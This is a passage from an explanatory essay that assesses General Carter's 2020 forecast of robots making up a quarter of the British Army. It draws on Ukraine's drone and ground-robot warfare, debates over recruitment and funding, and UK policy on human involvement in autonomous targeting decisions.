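Other people made Carter's guess sound more definite when they repeated it. "Robot soldiers" was a headline writers' phrase, while his own quoted words were "robots" and "autonomous platforms". UnHerd quoted Carter as saying that "robot soldiers could make up a quarter of the British Army by 2030". That sentence nearly matches the headline on RallyPoint's copy of the Guardian story, but the headline had "2030s". Dropping the "s" moves the deadline from 2039 to 2030. Jeffrey, in *UK Army could be 25-percent robotic by 2030, says British general*, made the same mistake and credited the interview to The Guardian instead of Sky News.

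*Britain's Future Robotic Army*, a later Forces News article, wrongly dates the remark to Remembrance Day 2019 and calls Carter Chief of General Staff, the head of the Army, a job he had left in 2018. The wrong year matters more than the wrong title because it puts the remark before the pandemic and the budget dispute that explain much of its timing.

### Was the technology good enough?

Kenneth Payne of King's College London wrote about Carter's remark in December 2020. He thought combat would stay human for a long time because robots and computers weren't good enough, and described the most advanced AI of the day as "closer to an abacus than it is Arnie". But he also expected armies to use large numbers of disposable machines to swamp an enemy's defences. He thought robots would first join platoons and eventually dominate tactical action, starting in the air and under the sea and reaching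 land last. He called this vision "far distant".

In the air, much of what Carter forecast arrived within about five years. AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026) cites a Latvian intelligence service's estimate that drones cause 70 to 80% of deaths and injuries on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Rushton's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) gives the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's count up to late October. Ukraine has an interest in a high number, and Latvia supports Ukraine, but only a very large error would change the overall picture.

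Payne was right about disposable mass but partly wrong about how armies would get it. He expected AI to provide it, because copying code is easier than training pilots, but Ukraine has mostly got it by training pilots. *Supporting and integrating Ukraine's unmanned systems training into Europe's Security Architecture* (Gill and Matlack, 2026) puts the number of operators Ukraine has trained in the tens of thousands. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) cites an estimate by the head of Ark Robotics, a manufacturer, that no more than 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Most other systems described as autonomous follow set routes or avoid simple obstacles, and their operators make the important decisions. Combat has therefore stayed human in the sense that people usually choose the targets, even though drones now inflict most of the casualties.

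The use of ground robots started later but has grown quickly. The figures below are from *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (The Insider, Bidochko, and Farrell, 2026).

| Month | Ground-robot missions in Ukraine | Military units using them |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,900 | 67 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 | 117 |
| April 2026 | Over 10,000 | No figure |
| May 2026 | No figure | 230 |
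| October 2026 | 31,398 | No figure |

Units earn points towards new equipment for each successful mission they log, so some of the growth may come from better record-keeping. The counts also vary. CEPA's *Ukraine's drone war comes down to earth* quotes a figure of just over 7,000 missions for April from Ukraine's defence minister. The increase is still large on any of these figures.

Very little of the ground robots' work is fighting. Small attack drones have made the area near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, so robots carry supplies in and wounded soldiers out. Bidochko reports that logistics and evacuation make up about 95% of ground-robot tasks in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, and combat only 2%.

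The robots' combat record is mixed. Payne accepted in 2020 that only infantry can hold ground. Ukrainian officers said in late 2025 that one remote-controlled robot with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*. It needed reloading and maintenance every 48 hours, so it depended on soldiers nearby. Robots captured a Russian position in the spring of 2026. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) advised against reading too much into this, because wheels and tracks can't cross many obstacles that infantry can climb, and jamming can cut the radio link to the operator. A fibre-optic cable avoids jamming but limits the robot's range and can break.

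In November 2026, Russian sources reported that 28 armed Ukrainian ground robots had carried out an assault near Lyman (Defense Express, *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*). Russian drones defeated the assault, according to Axe (2026) in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*.

Self-driving may be improving faster than robots' ability to carry out assaults. RAND's commentary in April described autonomous driving as a massive challenge, and a battlefield has no road markings to follow. By December, Katola (2026) had reported in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* that, according to the robots' manufacturer, Tencore, AI had driven them along a front-line route for 17 hours. Even if such trips become routine, they would mostly extend the supply work that robots already do.

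Ukraine's experience does not show that Britain should copy its army. *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, argues that relying too heavily on drones has caused Ukraine serious problems. Ukraine is also short of soldiers, and its slow-moving front suits machines that travel the same supply routes every day. A British force sent abroad would have to take its spare parts, repair teams and communications with it.

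### Was the number a bid for money?

Carter's critics saw the forecast as lobbying for military funding but disagreed about how effective it was. ITPro's *It's too late to let slip the robodogs of war* argued that hedging a specific figure with "I suspect" and "who knows" was a poor way to get money from a government. The Stop the War Coalition, a British anti-war group, saw the interview as the next step in a campaign for military investment and pointed to a £13 billion shortfall in the equipment budget. In *Britain's top general reminds us what Remembrance is really about*, published by the left-wing news site The Canary, Glenton (2020) complained that the media had offered little criticism of Carter's "lobbying for money and robot soldiers".

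The campaigners were right that Carter was asking for money, and he did so openly. Glenton quotes him saying of a multi-year budget that "we are going to argue for something like that". But the 30,000 figure was older than the budget dispute.

Carter argued that Britain had to keep up with modernising threats. He also warned that escalation and miscalculation had led to both world wars and could lead to another. The Stop the War Coalition replied that arms races had helped cause such wars, and that the money should be spent on climate change, jobs and health care. Fifteen months after the interview, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The invasion made Carter's warning about a major war look sensible, and the fighting since then has supported his view that uncrewed systems deserved investment. But the conflict doesn't show whether rearmament makes war more or less likely,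 or whether 30,000 robots would be better than 10,000 or 100,000.

ITPro wanted to spend on cyber warfare instead, since remote-controlled weapons such as drones had been around for years. That now looks like a bad reason to neglect them. Drones became far more important once they were cheap enough to lose, and this didn't require the humanoid soldiers the article mocked. Its complaint about vagueness has held up better, since six years later ministers still haven't said how many robots the Army should have.

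### Can robots make up for missing recruits?

Several outlets, including Digital Trends, connected the robots to the Army's recruitment problems. Futurism's *Top General Says "Robot Soldiers" Could Make Up 25 Percent* described them as partly a way to compensate for a drop in recruits. Carter didn't make that connection in his quoted November remarks, although his March breakdown, with only 40,000 regulars, certainly suggests it.

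In *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces* (2024), Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at RUSI, gives the best argument against this idea. He imagines a 12-soldier squad, divided into three teams, that receives a small armed robot and a surveillance drone. Two teams assault trenches and buildings and deal with prisoners. The robot can do none of that, so those teams stay the same size. The third team provides covering fire, which a robot can do better than a human machine gunner. But one soldier has to watch the robot, because it judges context badly, and a second has to stay with the first in case of injury. The drone operator, looking into goggles or at a screen, also needs protection. The squad becomes much more lethal but not necessarily smaller.

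Watling accepts that pooling the machines would save some people at the front, because two soldiers could oversee the engagements of a whole platoon's worth of anti-tank robots. But the Army would then need mechanics, software specialists and crews to recover broken vehicles. During trials on Salisbury Plain and in the United States, he saw autonomous vehicles drive into soft ground and get stuck. Better machines can also create new work. By the 2010s, one Reaper patrol could involve as many as 150 people, many of them analysing what it collected, although automation has since reduced the number.

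Evidence from Ukraine mostly supports him. RAND's commentary concluded that ground robots don't drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, because they still need operators, but that those operators survive when the robot is destroyed. Bidochko describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre mission. Ukraine's General Staff estimated in 2024 that systematic use of ground robots could cut personnel losses in the units they support by up to 30%. Keeping more soldiers alive helps an army short of recruits, but it doesn't mean that units can start with fewer of them.

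Ukraine wants to go further. The Insider reports a plan to replace up to 30% of personnel in the most difficult roles. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy set a goal of at least 50,000 ground robots in 2026. According to CEPA, the manufacturer NUMO Robotics thinks replacing most soldiers in front-line positions would take 150,000 to 200,000 robots a year, or five to nearly seven times Carter's total each year. NUMO would benefit from such orders, but the losses make a large number believable. Bidochko cites one brigade that was losing two to five ground robots a day in late 2025, a rate of roughly 700 to 1,800 a year.

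The shortage of operators is just as hard to overcome. Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally needs another operator. If that applied to Carter's force, running all 30,000 robots at once would occupy a third of its 90,000 people. An army would never use every machine at once, but it would also need shifts, repair teams and instructors. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, NATO countries can't assume they have the people or the training capacity for one operator per drone, especially when frequent updates require more training. The alternative is software that lets one person supervise many machines. Until that software works reliably in combat, robots are more useful for protecting soldiers than for replacing them.

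### Will people still decide whom to kill?

Giving one person many machines to supervise also leaves less time to check each decision to attack. In 2020, Ministry of Defence policy allowed such machines to fire only when a human operator told them to. Gizmodo illustrated this with the i9, an experimental British drone that carried two shotguns and used AI to identify targets indoors.

The ministry's 2022 policy on AI was less definite. It called weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" unacceptable. In Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the recognition that there should be a limit to what machines do, but said the policy lacked detail. That matters because "involvement" need not mean approving each shot. The Ministry of Defence has told Parliament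 that it means involvement throughout a system's life, "from development to deployment". A person who sets a weapon's limits before it leaves base is therefore involved in some sense. Payne had foreseen this arrangement in 2020 and described the human as "before the loop".

In 2023 James Cartlidge, then a defence minister, told MPs that Britain did not rule out putting AI into weapons. According to Forces News, he added that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". That December, a House of Lords committee published a report criticising the lack of an operational definition of autonomous weapons. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness had told the committee that the government seemed awkward about the term but had made "a good start" on policy overall.

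The government's reply did not supply the definition. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the UK government defined "fully autonomous" weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. This is close to circular, because it excludes weapons without the right amount of human involvement but doesn't specify how much is right.

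The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 then put more weight on speed. It proposed a £1 billion "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces, a broader version of what ASGARD does for the Army. In *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*, Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, objected that such a system could leave soldiers minutes or even seconds to decide whether a target was legitimate. She gave the example of NATO's Maven system, which might let a small team make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds for the whole team. At that pace, a person may still approve a strike but has little chance to notice that the system has mistaken a school bus for a tank.

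Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting "significantly erodes human oversight" and would inevitably mean more civilian casualties. The group's *Killing By Code* called the government's policy "vague to the point of meaninglessness" and described the Army's contracts with 26 companies for software to support targeting decisions.

The case for the network is that an army that decides too slowly may lose its target or its own soldiers. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* argues that the network could help the forces find and attack targets much faster, but that success depends partly on trust. A faster search could also give a commander more time to think about each target, and many of Maven's thousand decisions would not be strikes. But the time saved will help civilians only if commanders use some of it to check targets, and in a fast battle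 they will be under pressure to attack more targets instead.

By 2026 ministers were giving different signals. In *Armed Forces*, a written answer to Parliament on 23 April, Pollard (2026) ruled out autonomous capabilities without context-appropriate human involvement. By early June, the Financial Times had reported in *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* that ministers were re-examining the rule and that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain also needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required".

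The Defence Investment Plan followed on 30 June. According to the aviation website MiGFlug's article *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire*, the plan provides for at least some future weapons to make targeting decisions without a person authorising each strike. The government could argue that this fits the 2022 policy because people would still set the limits, but it is much harder to reconcile with the rule that applied to the i9.

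Spending on the digital targeting web has risen to £1.8 billion, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) called in October for firmer limits as the new government pressed ahead with military AI. In November, *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raised a more basic problem, the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. Without those records, it would be very hard to tell whether faster targeting was killing more civilians or fewer.
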